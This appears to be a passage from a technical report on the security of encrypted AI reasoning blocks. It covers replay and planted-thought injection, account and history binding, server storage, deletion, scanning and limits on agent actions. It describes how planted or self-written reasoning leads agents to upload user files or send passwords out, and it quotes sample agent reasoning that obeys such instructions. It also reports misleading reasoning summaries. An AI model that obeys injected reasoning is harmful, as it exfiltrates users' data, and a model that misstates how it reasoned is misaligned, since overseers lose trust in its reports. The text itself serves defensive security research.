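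### Merkle trees, forks and compaction

Customers have good reasons to change a conversation. They fork it to try two continuations from the same point, compact it when it gets too long, or move it to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues want to allow these changes, so they distinguish two guarantees. *Ordinality* means the server can confirm that one block came before another. *Full integrity* means it can confirm that nothing between them is missing. Ensuring full integrity with a chain of hashes takes a lot of computation, because removing one block forces the server to recompute every hash after it.

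Their solution is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Suppose a session has four blocks with hashes b₁ to b₄. The server hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

b₁₂ = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

b₃₄ = H(b₃ ‖ b₄)

root = H(b₁₂ ‖ b₃₄)

The root depends on every block and on their order. To check block 3, the server needs only that block and the hashes b₄ and b₁₂ to recompute the root. In a tree of 1,024 blocks, it would need ten hashes. If the client drops blocks 1 and 2 to save space, b₁₂ can replace them, and the server can still confirm that blocks 3 and 4 are intact and in order. A fork shares the tree up to the point where it branches off, then extends it separately.

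In the proposal, the provider stores the root, or a few hashes from just below it. This takes very little space, but the root changes with every new block, so the server has to maintain state for each conversation. The server could instead authenticate the root and give it to the client, but the client could then return an old root with the old conversation. The server would have to accept them because a legitimate fork looks exactly the same.

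The tree has the same gap as the equation. Its leaves are reasoning blocks, so it can establish their order but not what the user wrote or the tools returned between them.

Panfilov and colleagues expected that binding each block to the complete earlier transcript would break forks, compaction and model switching. Anthropic's rules suggest that forks are less of a problem, because only blocks that come after a change fail. A client that goes back to an earlier point keeps every message before that point, so the blocks there should still pass.

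Anthropic also found a compromise between the two guarantees that doesn't require a tree. The client may remove reasoning blocks from the start of the history, but if it removes one from the middle, every later block becomes invalid.

### Accepting each block only once

Another proposed property is non-replayability, which means the server should never accept the same block twice, even within one session. Taken literally, this is incompatible with a stateless API. In a 50-turn conversation with a model that keeps old reasoning, the client legitimately sends the first block 49 times, but a server enforcing this rule would reject it the second time.

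The provider could issue fresh copies of all the blocks with every response and mark the old ones as used. But if the network lost a response, the client would be left with used blocks and no replacements. Forks would also fail, because the second branch needs blocks that the first has already used. The server would also have to keep a record of used blocks for as long as they could come back. A milder version would treat a returned block as a replay only if it came back in a different context, but binding already prevents that.

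Even if it were practical, the rule would do little against planted blocks. An attacker could save a block without returning it, so the first victim's request would be its first use. The attacker would need a new block for each victim, but blocks are easy to make.

Looking for unusual patterns seems more promising. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers flag accounts that send the same block in unrelated sessions, and revoke individual blocks when they detect abuse. A popular trace with a planted block would produce a similar pattern, since many accounts would send the same block. The provider would need to keep some record of the blocks it receives, but a list of revoked blocks could be short. The researchers also recommend comparing leaked text with decoded reasoning. This could reveal that someone has extracted a model's reasoning, but it would not identify a planted block.

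### What binding costs customers

Many ordinary programs edit their conversation history for harmless reasons. On models with full-history binding, a program invalidates later reasoning if it updates the current time in the system message, adds a tool, or inserts a reminder for one turn and then removes it. An image can cause the same failure if its web address returns a different picture on the next request. Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits, such as appending a new system message instead of changing the old one.

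Compaction makes blocks fail the check only when the client keeps some of the old reasoning. A client that replaces the entire history with a summary sends back no old blocks to check. But if it summarises only the oldest turns and keeps the recent ones word for word, the blocks in those recent turns fail because the messages before them have changed.

Since September 14, Anthropic's server has been able to write a signed summary that the client sends in place of the old messages. The kept reasoning can stay valid because the check starts from the summary. However, the signature cannot show whether the summary has picked up an attacker's instruction, as the summaries in Dabirsiaghi's experiments did.

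Account binding has also caused problems. LiteLLM's customers ran into OpenAI's organisation check because they spread requests over several accounts. Kankute and colleagues rejected the workaround of sending all of a user's requests to the same deployment, because with N deployments the user would get only 1/N of the available quota. In *Codex App*, another forum member could suggest only one way to continue the blocked session, which was to delete the reasoning items by hand from the files on the user's computer, and warned that tool calls might fail next.

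A provider can also break valid blocks by mistake, and stricter checks create more chances to do so. On January 23, 2026, blocks from one cloud platform stopped working on others, according to Anthropic's incident report *Elevated errors* (2026). Anthropic fixed the fault that morning, but the damaged blocks remained in customers' stored conversations, so responses from an eight-hour window could still cause errors later if a client sent them to a different platform.

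Providers can drop a block that fails a check and let the request continue. Anthropic always does this when a block is used with the wrong account or model. When the history has changed, it returns an error by default, but customers can choose to have the block dropped. After a block is dropped, the model has to reason again, which uses more tokens. A victim who gets an error can see that something is wrong with an imported trace, but a customer who doesn't check for dropped blocks may never find out that someone tried to plant one.

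### Which models may read a block

Panfilov and colleagues also propose model isolation, in which the API rejects any block that a different model version produced. This would have stopped both demonstrations, because o4-mini wrote the block for GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 wrote the one for Opus 4.7. An attacker could respond by using the victim's model to write the block.

Anthropic uses a looser rule, which mostly allows reading in one direction. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 can read blocks from earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but not from any Fable or Mythos model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks and those of many weaker models, but no other model can read theirs.

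One-way isolation protects the reasoning of the strongest models from extraction through weaker ones. It doesn't stop blocks from moving from a weaker model to a stronger one, as they did in the planted-block demonstrations, so the account and history checks have to prevent that attack.

Blocks from older models are a possible gap. Anthropic's account rule covers only blocks from four recent models, and Haiku 4.5 isn't one of them. Opus 5.5 can still read Haiku 4.5's blocks, and it is unclear whether the history check applies to blocks from models released before the check existed. If it doesn't, a planted thought from Haiku 4.5 might still work in someone else's conversation with Opus 5.5. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The demonstrated attacks had already stopped working in August, so Anthropic may have a protection it has not documented.

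### Nonces, keys and old traces

All these bindings fail if an attacker can forge the tag. Under some common schemes, a repeated nonce could let an attacker do this and then write any account or history into the associated data. The risk is greater when all customers share one key, because each nonce must then be unique across all their blocks. Panfilov and colleagues recommend drawing each nonce from a cryptographically secure random generator and checking that it is new before issuing the block. If many servers work in parallel, that check requires either a shared record of used nonces or a separate range of nonces for each server.

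In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green urges providers to improve their key management and make replay across accounts and sessions impossible. A provider could reduce such replay by deriving a separate key for each account from a master key, which would also make repeated nonces rarer. Spreading a trillion blocks with 12-byte random nonces evenly over a million keys would cut the chance of a repeat under the same key from about 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 160 billion.

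Binding does not affect existing blocks, which record neither an account nor a conversation history and appear in thousands of public traces. The only remedy is key rotation, in which the provider switches to a new key and refuses every block made with the old one. Panfilov and colleagues propose this mainly to protect the secrets in published traces, but it would also disable any blocks planted in them. However, honest customers would lose the reasoning in their stored sessions.

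To soften this, the researchers suggest a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. Customers could submit their archives during this time and get back blocks in the new format. But an attacker can keep using the old format until the period ends, so the protection begins only then.

If a provider reissues old blocks without confirming who owned the original session, a company could unknowingly submit a poisoned trace and receive the planted block back with a valid binding to its own account. Panfilov and colleagues want the provider to confirm ownership first, but the old blocks don't contain that information. The provider would need other records, which it may not have for customers whose data it promised not to keep. No provider appears to have announced either a rotation or a reissuing service.

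### What the providers changed

Green reported his replays to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications. Green had found no serious use for the replays, but he advised both companies to fix the weakness before someone else did.

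The response to the extraction and injection attacks a few months later was very different, and those attacks had stopped working before the paper came out in August. In their post with Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to stricter validation, such as a hash of session-specific information that ties each block to its original conversation and model.

This description is too strong for Anthropic, whose models can still read many blocks from other Claude models and whose history check does not yet apply to everyone. The company introduced the check with Fable 5.1 on September 1 and added account binding with Sonnet 5.5 on September 28. It first enforced both for all customers with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The table shows the rules as of December 1, 2026.

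| Claude models | History check on by default | Blocks readable only by the same or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | No |

On older accounts, a block with the wrong history still reaches Opus 5.5 by default. Anthropic enabled the check for new accounts first because it sees the most distillation there. This makes sense against distillers, who open many fake accounts, but the victims of a planted block are more likely to be established customers. These customers can enable the check by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` in their requests.

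Anthropic wants account binding to keep leaked transcripts from exposing private information and to stop distillers from moving transcripts they have collected to a new account after a ban.

These later rules cannot explain why the attacks on Claude had already failed in August. Anthropic mentions earlier measures against distillation, including limits on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones, and these could have stopped the extraction. But they would not have stopped Haiku 4.5 from passing a thought to Opus 4.7, so either Anthropic made another change it has not described, or the researchers' retests did not include that case.

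Less is known about the other companies. OpenAI's error messages from February show that it compared organisations in at least some cases, and its current documentation restricts which models can reuse each other's reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have confirmed that it ties blocks to a conversation. The claim that they do rests on the Snyk post and on the researchers' report that their attacks no longer worked.

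## Storing reasoning on the server, deleting it or showing it

Binding limits where an encrypted block works, but customers still have to keep and return text they cannot read. In their post with Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues say the problem exists only because providers both hide the reasoning and leave clients to store it. A provider that gave up either practice would no longer need portable encrypted blocks. It could keep the reasoning on its own servers, delete it after use, or let customers read it.

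### An identifier instead of a block

With server storage, the client never holds the reasoning in any form:

1. The model reasons and answers. The server saves the reasoning under a random identifier, along with the account and conversation it belongs to.
2. The server sends the client the answer and the identifier.
3. The client sends the identifier back with its next message.
4. The server looks up the record and checks that it belongs to this account and this conversation.
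5. The server puts the stored reasoning into the model's context.

A long enough identifier is practically impossible to guess. The identifiers in OpenAI's guide for o3 and o4-mini have 48 characters after a short prefix. The first eight encode the creation time, but the other 40 leave too many possibilities to try.

Copying an identifier is much easier, because identifiers end up in logs, saved conversations and sometimes a visitor's browser. Without step 4, an attacker could make a model reason about a malicious rule, note the identifier and insert it into a victim's request. Server storage prevents replay only if the server makes these checks, and it doesn't fully prevent extraction, although Panfilov and colleagues write that it "fundamentally precludes" both. Qu and colleagues got models to repeat their own hidden reasoning between tool calls, which requires no portable block.

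Checking the account is not enough because all of an application's visitors share one. The server also has to make sure that the reasoning is used only in its original conversation. OpenAI's guide describes identifiers for whole responses and for single pieces of reasoning. When the client sends a response identifier, the server also retrieves the earlier messages, so an attacker cannot separate the reasoning from the request that produced it. When the client sends an identifier for a single piece of reasoning, it chooses the surrounding messages itself, so the server has to compare them with the originals.

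With response identifiers, an intruder could instead replace the saved identifier with one from another conversation in the same account. The model would then continue from that other conversation, while many applications would still display their own copy of the original. The application could detect this by retrieving the stored response and comparing it with its own copy.

OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models lists several checks of this kind. The API removes reasoning that comes from another organisation. On GPT-6.2 and later, it also removes reasoning if the customer's identifier for the end user has changed or someone has edited the earlier conversation. OpenAI does not separately explain how it applies these rules to stored reasoning.

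### What storage costs

Some APIs already store data by default. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days, but this limit doesn't apply to conversation objects. A newer interface for Gemini keeps data for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others, according to Google's guide *Interactions API*. VentureBeat reports that Google stores the model's "thought" processes as well as the messages and tool outputs.

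Disk space is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. The encrypted block in an example by Panfilov and colleagues has 36,180 characters, so a billion blocks of that size would fill about 36 terabytes. The researchers expect extra database costs and a considerably more complicated API. The server has to find the right record quickly wherever a request arrives, and delete it on time. But clients upload less, and Google says server-side storage lowers token costs because the server can reuse more earlier computation. OpenAI still bills customers for all the earlier tokens.

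Customers who forbid data retention cannot use server storage. OpenAI keeps storage off for them even if they enable it in a request. Turning storage off in Google's interface prevents customers from continuing a conversation by identifier, according to skills.sh's *gemini interactions api*, a guide for coding agents.

Keeping the reasoning briefly in memory might be a compromise. In one OpenAI mode, the client holds a connection open and the server keeps that connection's recent responses in memory. If the server no longer has a response, the client sends the full history again. A version that never wrote reasoning to disk might satisfy a no-retention agreement, but the model would lose its reasoning whenever the connection failed.

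Storage also makes conversations less portable. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API did not provide encrypted reasoning for stored responses. Without it, the developer could no longer move a conversation between projects or resume it after 30 days. The same restriction would apply to an attacker only if the API accepted no encrypted blocks from elsewhere. If an API supports both stored reasoning and encrypted blocks, someone who can add items to a request may be able to add a block even if the application normally uses identifiers.

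### Deleting reasoning after use

Panfilov and colleagues also ask whether providers need to preserve reasoning at all. They describe an ephemeral mode, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons and writes its output.
2. The server deletes the reasoning without storing it or sending it to the client.
3. The client's next request contains only readable messages and tool results.
4. The model reasons again from those.

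The server can then reject any reasoning that a client submits, since no legitimate client has any.

Tool calls make it difficult to delete reasoning. If the server deletes it as soon as the agent asks to open `tests/test_auth.py`, the agent no longer has its plan when it receives the file. If the server waits until the end of the turn, the provider again has to keep the reasoning across several requests, either in an encrypted block or in temporary storage.

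The researchers mention `preserve_thinking`, a setting in recent Qwen models, as an example of ephemeral reasoning. Turning preservation off keeps old thinking out of the model's context. This differs slightly from the ephemeral mode, because the client can still have the old reasoning in its records.

Several studies from 2026 found that models perform worse without their earlier reasoning. *DeepTool* (2026) tested a model that alternates between thinking and using tools. Preserving the thinking between steps improved results on all seven benchmarks, including a 3.2% gain on MATH500, a collection of mathematics problems. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compared keeping earlier thinking with removing it before each call to the model. Keeping it gave consistently better results on agent tasks, especially in software engineering and long searches.

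*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping old reasoning improved results on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use, by about 2–5%. This is close to the 3% gain that OpenAI reported for its models on SWE-bench.

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in simulated dialogues without tools and found a different result. When the model kept its reasoning across user messages, its average results fell in social situations, emotional support and appeals for donations. Only its average margin in bargaining improved, from 0.51 to 0.57. Deleting reasoning when the user sends a new message may therefore do little harm in ordinary conversation, while deleting it between tool calls is more likely to worsen results.

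These comparisons may partly reflect how each model was trained. MiniMax designed its models to carry all their reasoning forward, so removing it also gives them unfamiliar input. OpenAI said it had trained o3 and o4-mini to work best without reasoning from earlier turns. Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts models for developers, advises developers to keep or delete old reasoning in use just as they did in training. A model trained from the start with old reasoning deleted might perform better without it than these studies suggest.

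Deleting old reasoning has mixed effects on cost. It frees space in the context window, but the model may have to work out the same things again. It can also interfere with caching, in which the provider reuses its computation for the part of a request that matches an earlier one, because the provider has to recompute everything after the deleted reasoning. For o4-mini, OpenAI charged 75% less for cached input.

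### Readable reasoning with a tag

A provider can detect changes to the reasoning without hiding it. Panfilov and colleagues list confidentiality and integrity as separate functions of an encrypted block, although they don't work out a design that gives up only confidentiality. It could look like this:

1. The server computes a tag for the reasoning and sends the client the readable text with the tag.
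2. The user or a filter inspects the text. The client can drop a suspicious block.
3. The client returns the remaining blocks unchanged.
4. The server checks each tag and gives the model the same text that the client could read.

The provider could use the AEAD scheme described earlier. It would move the reasoning R from the encrypted part to the associated data, which stays readable:

Encrypt(K, N, A ‖ R, empty) = (empty, T)

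Changing a word of R would make the check fail. If the provider used a digital signature instead, someone who downloaded a trace could check its reasoning themselves before resuming it. Either version would still need binding to prevent replay.

Without a tag, an attacker could simply write the reasoning by hand, as with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Inspection would probably have exposed the planted PowerPoint rule, because a filter for unfamiliar web addresses could have found the upload address. A rule without such a clue would be harder to spot among tens of thousands of tokens. Some reasoning is also barely legible. Panfilov and colleagues found garbled and fragmentary passages more often in GPT's reasoning than in Claude's or Gemini's.

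Users could see which blocks contained their passwords before sharing a trace. They would have to remove those blocks entirely rather than redact only the passwords, because any edit to a block would invalidate its tag.

### The four attack routes without encrypted blocks

No published experiment appears to have tested planted reasoning against these designs, so the outcomes in the table are inferred from how the designs work. They assume that the server accepts no encrypted blocks, except in designs that delete reasoning only at the end of the turn.

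| Route | Server storage with account and conversation checks | Deletion after every output | Deletion at the end of the turn | Readable reasoning with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported trace | Stops it, because the publisher's identifiers fail in the victim's account | Stops it | Stops blocks in finished turns, but not in an unfinished one | Makes the instruction readable; stops it only if someone notices or binding rejects it |
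| Client-submitted block | Stops reasoning from other accounts or chats | Stops it | Leaves unfinished turns open | Lets the application filter the text |
| Intermediary insertion | Stops inserted reasoning, but an intruder might swap conversation identifiers | Stops it | Leaves unfinished turns open | Helps only if someone inspects the request after the intermediary has changed it |
| Self-written injection | No effect | Removes the copy in the reasoning, but not the original or copies in visible output | Removes the copy only when the turn ends | Makes the copy readable, but its tag is valid |

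Storing reasoning on the server does not stop self-written injection, because the victim's own model writes the reasoning. Suppose a comment in `tests/test_auth.py` gives a false address for the project's test server, and the agent notes the address in its reasoning. The server saves this note under the right account and conversation, and all its checks succeed when it returns the note to the model on the next turn. Deleting the comment from the user's copy of the file does not change the stored note.

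Even a check on the earlier conversation may not remove the note. On OpenAI's newest models, rewriting a tool result invalidates the reasoning that follows, but deleting the whole result does not by itself. A user who deletes the entire message containing the malicious comment could therefore leave the agent's restatement of it in place.

If the reasoning were readable, the user could find the note and remove it, but only if they recognised that the address was false. Deleting the reasoning removes the note even if nobody notices it, but the agent may already have copied the address into a configuration file or its answer. The original comment also stays in the context if the client keeps sending it.

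### Whether to encrypt reasoning at all

Readable reasoning would give competitors the training material that encryption is meant to protect. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries. A small Qwen model trained on these reconstructions scored 76.0% on MATH500, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone. The original reasoning could be even more valuable. But the experiment also shows that providers give away part of this value when they publish summaries.

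The other argument for secrecy is that a model can consider dangerous information without passing it on. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to think about why some cars are easy to steal but give only advice for manufacturers. Its answer was harmless, but its hidden reasoning described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A provider could train the model to avoid such material in its reasoning too, but the researchers warn that this could make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad behavior, because the model might learn to make its reasoning look acceptable.

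A provider could publish most reasoning and encrypt only the passages that its safety systems flag, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would leave few places to hide a malicious rule, but an attacker might get the model to restate the rule while reasoning about a dangerous topic, so that the provider encrypts both together.

Panfilov and colleagues object to encrypting reasoning because it can hide prompt injections and privacy violations from users. Summaries are a poor substitute for the reasoning because they can mislead customers about how the model reached its answer. For one competition problem, the summary showed Opus 4.8 working through the geometry step by step, but in the decoded reasoning the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer.

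The researchers also argue that readable reasoning would let many users look for problems, not just a few safety researchers inside the companies. Commercial concerns aside, they consider access to the full reasoning better for monitoring. But in their post with Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues leave open whether providers should encrypt the reasoning.

One suggestion is that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which competitors have less reason to copy. This would have made the planted thought from o4-mini readable, but an attacker could switch to a model whose reasoning was still encrypted. To prevent that, newer models would have to reject encrypted blocks from other conversations.

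## Limiting what decrypted reasoning can do

Binding and server storage don't stop an injection that the model writes into its own reasoning, because the reasoning that repeats the malicious comment from `tests/test_auth.py` is genuine and in its proper place. Protecting against it requires checking what the reasoning contains or limiting what the agent can do after reading it.

Agents sometimes adopt outside text as their own plan. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models summarise a business document that contained a malicious task, either to give an attacker remote control of the agent's computer or to add a backdoor to a code repository. When the text imitated MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning, including the markers around it, that model completed the remote-control task in 42% of runs and the backdoor task in 50%. GLM-5.2 completed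 them in 16% and 0% of runs when the text imitated its reasoning. Neither model completed either task when the document presented it as ordinary instructions.

In about 70% of the runs with imitation reasoning, MiniMax's final answer did not mention the injection, but it almost always mentioned the ordinary instructions. The imitation came from reasoning the model had written while carrying out the same tasks on request, so it supplied a working plan as well as a familiar style, and the study can't separate their effects. But a model that follows an injected thought without mentioning it may also restate it without a warning, and the instruction would then carry into later turns as an ordinary part of the plan.

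### Scanning reasoning after decryption

A provider could scan the reasoning after decrypting it and before adding it to the context. This could catch instructions from all four attack routes, because the scan doesn't depend on how the instructions got into the block.

Searching for suspicious instructions is not enough, since careful reasoning contains them too. The agent might respond to the malicious comment in any of these ways:

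- "This comment tells me to send the passwords to an outside address. The user didn't ask for that, so I'll ignore it."
- "This comment may be an injection, but the tests might depend on it. I'll send the passwords first."
- "Fix the assertion, rerun the tests, send the passwords to the backup address."

Only the reasoning that ignores the comment is safe, but a filter that looks for words such as "injection" or "outside address" would flag it and let the plain to-do list through. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a judge model to sort such cases by whether the reasoning doesn't consider the risk, recognises it without defending against it, or rejects the instruction and acts accordingly. The judge also receives the action that followed, which helps when the agent has already started to obey. It helps less with a standing rule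 like the PowerPoint backup, which may stay in the reasoning for many turns before anything triggers it. Most legitimate reasoning doesn't mention a risk either, so the lack of a mention isn't enough reason to drop a block.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much an agent's reasoning reveals about what it will do. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for testing prompt injection. They replayed each run up to the step where the agent read an injection, then generated the rest several times to see how often it obeyed. With reasoning turned off, the situation at that step accounted for 91% of the variation in whether Qwen3-8B obeyed. With reasoning on, it accounted for 62%, so more of the decision came later. In the banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning accounted for about 55% of the remaining variation.

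The researchers then gave the unfinished reasoning to other models and asked how likely the agent was to obey the injected instruction. Cheaper monitors, such as GPT-4o, did significantly worse than was possible from the reasoning in all 15 comparisons. Stronger monitors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in only 3 of 18. A scanner for returned blocks would have the complete reasoning, but the monitors in the study had a larger advantage because their prompts included the injected instruction.

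Another of the study's monitors worked without this help. The agent continued four times from the same point, and a judge checked whether the resulting tool calls followed a planted instruction, without being told what the instruction was. With GPT-5 as the judge, this method never did significantly worse than the reasoning allowed. A provider could generate trial continuations from a decrypted block before running the real one. This would multiply the computation, and the provider would have to repeat the trials every turn, because the PowerPoint rule would have no effect in a trial without a PowerPoint file.

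Existing detectors would need changes before they could scan reasoning. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a rule-based monitor, instructs its judge that an injection can only be in untrusted context and never in the model's response or thinking, so it would probably miss a planted block. Detectors can also miss malicious instructions that sound harmless, even in ordinary documents. When *Confidently Wrong* (2026) placed one in a normal document, three detectors gave it scores between 0.003 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1. The PowerPoint rule had similarly harmless wording.

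Detectors also raise false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports substantial error rates on legitimate questions about prompt injection. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), adding harmless examples to the training data helps mainly with inputs that resemble those examples. A scanner might therefore drop the reasoning of an agent working on security software. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by separating instructions that fit the task from those that conflict with it. A scanner for reasoning would need a similar distinction, since a model's plans consist largely of instructions to itself.

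Running a large model on every block would be slow, so a provider might start with a probe of the model's internal state, which adds little computation. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that standard probes for tool results flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an attack. Training on matched harmless examples reduced this to 3–16%. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal tool results, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. The figure fell to 82% in applications that were not in the training data.

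Suppose a probe performed equally well on reasoning, and 100 in a million blocks contained a malicious instruction. The probe would catch 95 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless blocks. A slower check, taking roughly a second per block, could review all the flagged blocks, but it would have to be right almost every time. Otherwise, customers would lose harmless reasoning far more often than the provider stopped an attack. Kale and Vishwanath did not test their probes on decrypted reasoning or against attackers who try to evade them.

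Screening files and web pages before the model reads them could prevent some self-written injections. Illendula and colleagues suggest a classifier that recognises text in the style of the deployed model's reasoning. It would be useless on decrypted reasoning, because the model's genuine reasoning has the same style. Deleting reasoning markers from incoming text is simpler but unreliable. It cut MiniMax's rates to 8% and 10%, but in a separate test of protecting customer data, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leaked data about as often without the markers as with them.

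### Labelling the sources of reasoning

A developer can mark tool results as untrusted before the model reads them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in agents, includes a defence that wraps each result in a label such as `FILE_CONTENT` and adds a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data.

Reasoning is harder to label because it mixes the comment in `tests/test_auth.py` with the user's request and the model's own ideas. The server could record in the associated data that the model had read a file before writing the block, and nobody could remove this label without invalidating the tag. However, nearly every block that a coding agent produces would carry the label. The label might also have little effect on the model, since style could outweigh markers in the experiments on role confusion.

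Tracing individual values seems more practical. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a judge model to review high-risk tool calls, giving it the user's request and the source of each argument, such as the email that contained an account number. In the PowerPoint test, the attacker's address appeared nowhere in the readable conversation, so a search for its source would have found nothing. An application could run this search on tool calls and generated scripts without decrypting anything. The search would raise false alarms for addresses that the model knows from training, such as that of a public software archive.

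An attacker who controls an imported trace could put the address in an old tool result, but the search would then attribute it to untrusted text rather than the user. Software, not the agent, should determine the source. The instructions for *Agent-Sentry* warn that agents sometimes follow an instruction from a document but attribute the value to the user.

### Training models not to obey their earlier reasoning

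To defend against theft of reasoning, Panfilov and colleagues propose training models to refuse requests to copy out hidden reasoning, even if the block is valid. This would make it harder to extract a strong model's reasoning through a weaker one. It would not stop an injection, because a model can obey a planted rule about backups without revealing the rule.

Training against injection would have to teach the model that its earlier reasoning may explain a plan but can't authorise a new kind of action. A developer could take ordinary agent runs, insert thoughts that call for an upload the user didn't request, and reward the model for finishing the user's task without the upload. The training would also need runs with a legitimate plan in the earlier reasoning, or the model might learn to start again after every tool call.

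Some cases would remain ambiguous. If a user asked for backups at the start of a long conversation and compaction later removed the request from the readable history, the model's reasoning could be the only record of a real authorisation, and that record would look just like the planted rule.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model this way. Existing methods mostly teach models to ignore instructions in data, and Schmotz and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for skill files, which consist entirely of instructions. The same objection applies to reasoning. Schmotz and colleagues also tested written policies in the system message. Prohibiting the injected action lowered the average rate at which three models carried it out from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the policy explicitly permitted the action, the models still carried it out only 43.1% of the time on average.

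Letting the model reason more cannot reliably replace training. In tests by Jia and colleagues, turning reasoning on made Qwen3 less likely to follow injections but made Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to. For agents that reason, two runs of the same task gave conflicting results up to 35% of the time, so anyone evaluating a newly trained model would have to repeat each test several times.

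### Detecting replays and revoking blocks

Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging unusual replays and revoking the blocks involved, which doesn't require the provider to interpret every block. The provider could recognise replays by keeping a hash of each block along with the accounts and conversations in which it appeared. Many decryption errors from one account are another warning sign, since they could come from someone testing altered blocks. Refusing a malicious block by its hash is less disruptive than rotating keys, because all other blocks stay valid.

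A harmless trace that many people resume produces the same pattern as a poisoned one, so the provider would still have to read the block to tell them apart. Monitoring also misses self-written injections and blocks made for a single victim, because neither appears in unrelated conversations. Monitoring would help most with older blocks and with customers whose accounts don't yet have the stricter binding checks. Panfilov and colleagues don't report testing either measure, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

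Someone must also identify the block before it can be revoked, which may happen only after an unexplained upload. *AgentTracer* (2026) reconstructs attacks by tracing an agent's tool calls back to the injected text. It compares the agent's reasoning with the calls it made, because written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of an action. Investigators would need the provider to decrypt the reasoning to apply this method to a planted block.

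### Checks in the application

Application developers can't read the blocks, but they can control which ones they forward. The simplest precaution is to strip all reasoning blocks from an imported trace before continuing it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that publishers strip these blocks to protect private data, and doing so also removes planted ones. Stripping leaves any instructions in the trace's readable text, and the agent loses the reasoning behind its earlier steps. A developer who strips the blocks should resume from the end of a completed turn, because some models reject an unfinished tool call without its reasoning.

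An application should also refuse reasoning items from end users. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green advises developers to sanitise chat inputs. The application should accept only text from end users and build the message list itself.

Some applications let the visitor's browser keep the conversation, so they have to accept blocks from outside. They can check those blocks against a record of what the provider sent. Suppose the coding agent runs on such a website:

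1. The user writes "Fix the failing test." The provider returns a reasoning block and the question about the file.
2. The application computes a hash of the block and saves it on its own server under conversation 17, message 2. It then sends the block and the question to the browser.
3. The user answers "tests/test_auth.py". The browser sends back the whole conversation, to which the user has added a planted block made with their own API account.
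4. The application confirms that conversation 17 belongs to this user and hashes both blocks. The original matches the entry for message 2, and the planted block matches nothing.
5. The application removes the planted block and forwards the rest to the provider.

In symbols, the application accepts block B at position n of conversation c only if

H(B) = saved[c, n]

A block from the user's previous chat, conversation 16, would also fail the check, even though the application once received it. Account binding can't prevent this reuse when all visitors share the company's account. The check also works with any provider and needs no change to the API. It doesn't protect the readable messages, so the user could still change "Fix" to "Delete". To prevent that, the application can include the earlier messages in the hash or keep the whole conversation on its server.

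The record can also expose tampering with saved conversations, provided the intruder can't change the hashes too. A compromised relay could evade the check by adding a block after the application has checked the request, or by attaching one to the provider's response so that the application records it as genuine. Self-written injection also passes the check because the application did receive the block in that conversation.

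### Limits on the agent's actions

Some protections work even if nobody detects the malicious instruction. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving agents only the permissions they need and requiring authorisation for actions with outside effects. The table applies four such limits to the two upload demonstrations. Nobody appears to have tested these limits against planted blocks, so the outcomes in the table are inferred from how the attacks worked.

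| Limit | Slide script from GPT-5.6 Sol | Research run with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions for the agent | No effect, because the model only writes text | Stops the upload if the agent can't send files |
| Restricted network destinations | Stops the upload if the restriction covers the computer that runs the script | Stops uploads to the attacker's server |
| Confirmation by the user | Helps only if the user reads the script | Gives the user a chance to refuse each upload |
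| Actions fixed in advance | No effect, because the upload is part of the requested script | Stops the upload if the plan doesn't include it |

These limits hinder some tasks more than others. A script that edits a slide can run without network access, so isolating it has almost no downside. A research agent may have to download models and data, so its connection can't be cut altogether. A list of permitted destinations would still block the attacker's server, but the attacker could plant an instruction to publish the agent's notes on a permitted site, such as Hugging Face. Allowing downloads but not uploads would reduce this risk. Illendula and colleagues also recommend alerting the user to activity that doesn't fit the task, such as a network connection while the agent is summarising a document. Unusual activity is harder to define in a ten-hour research run.

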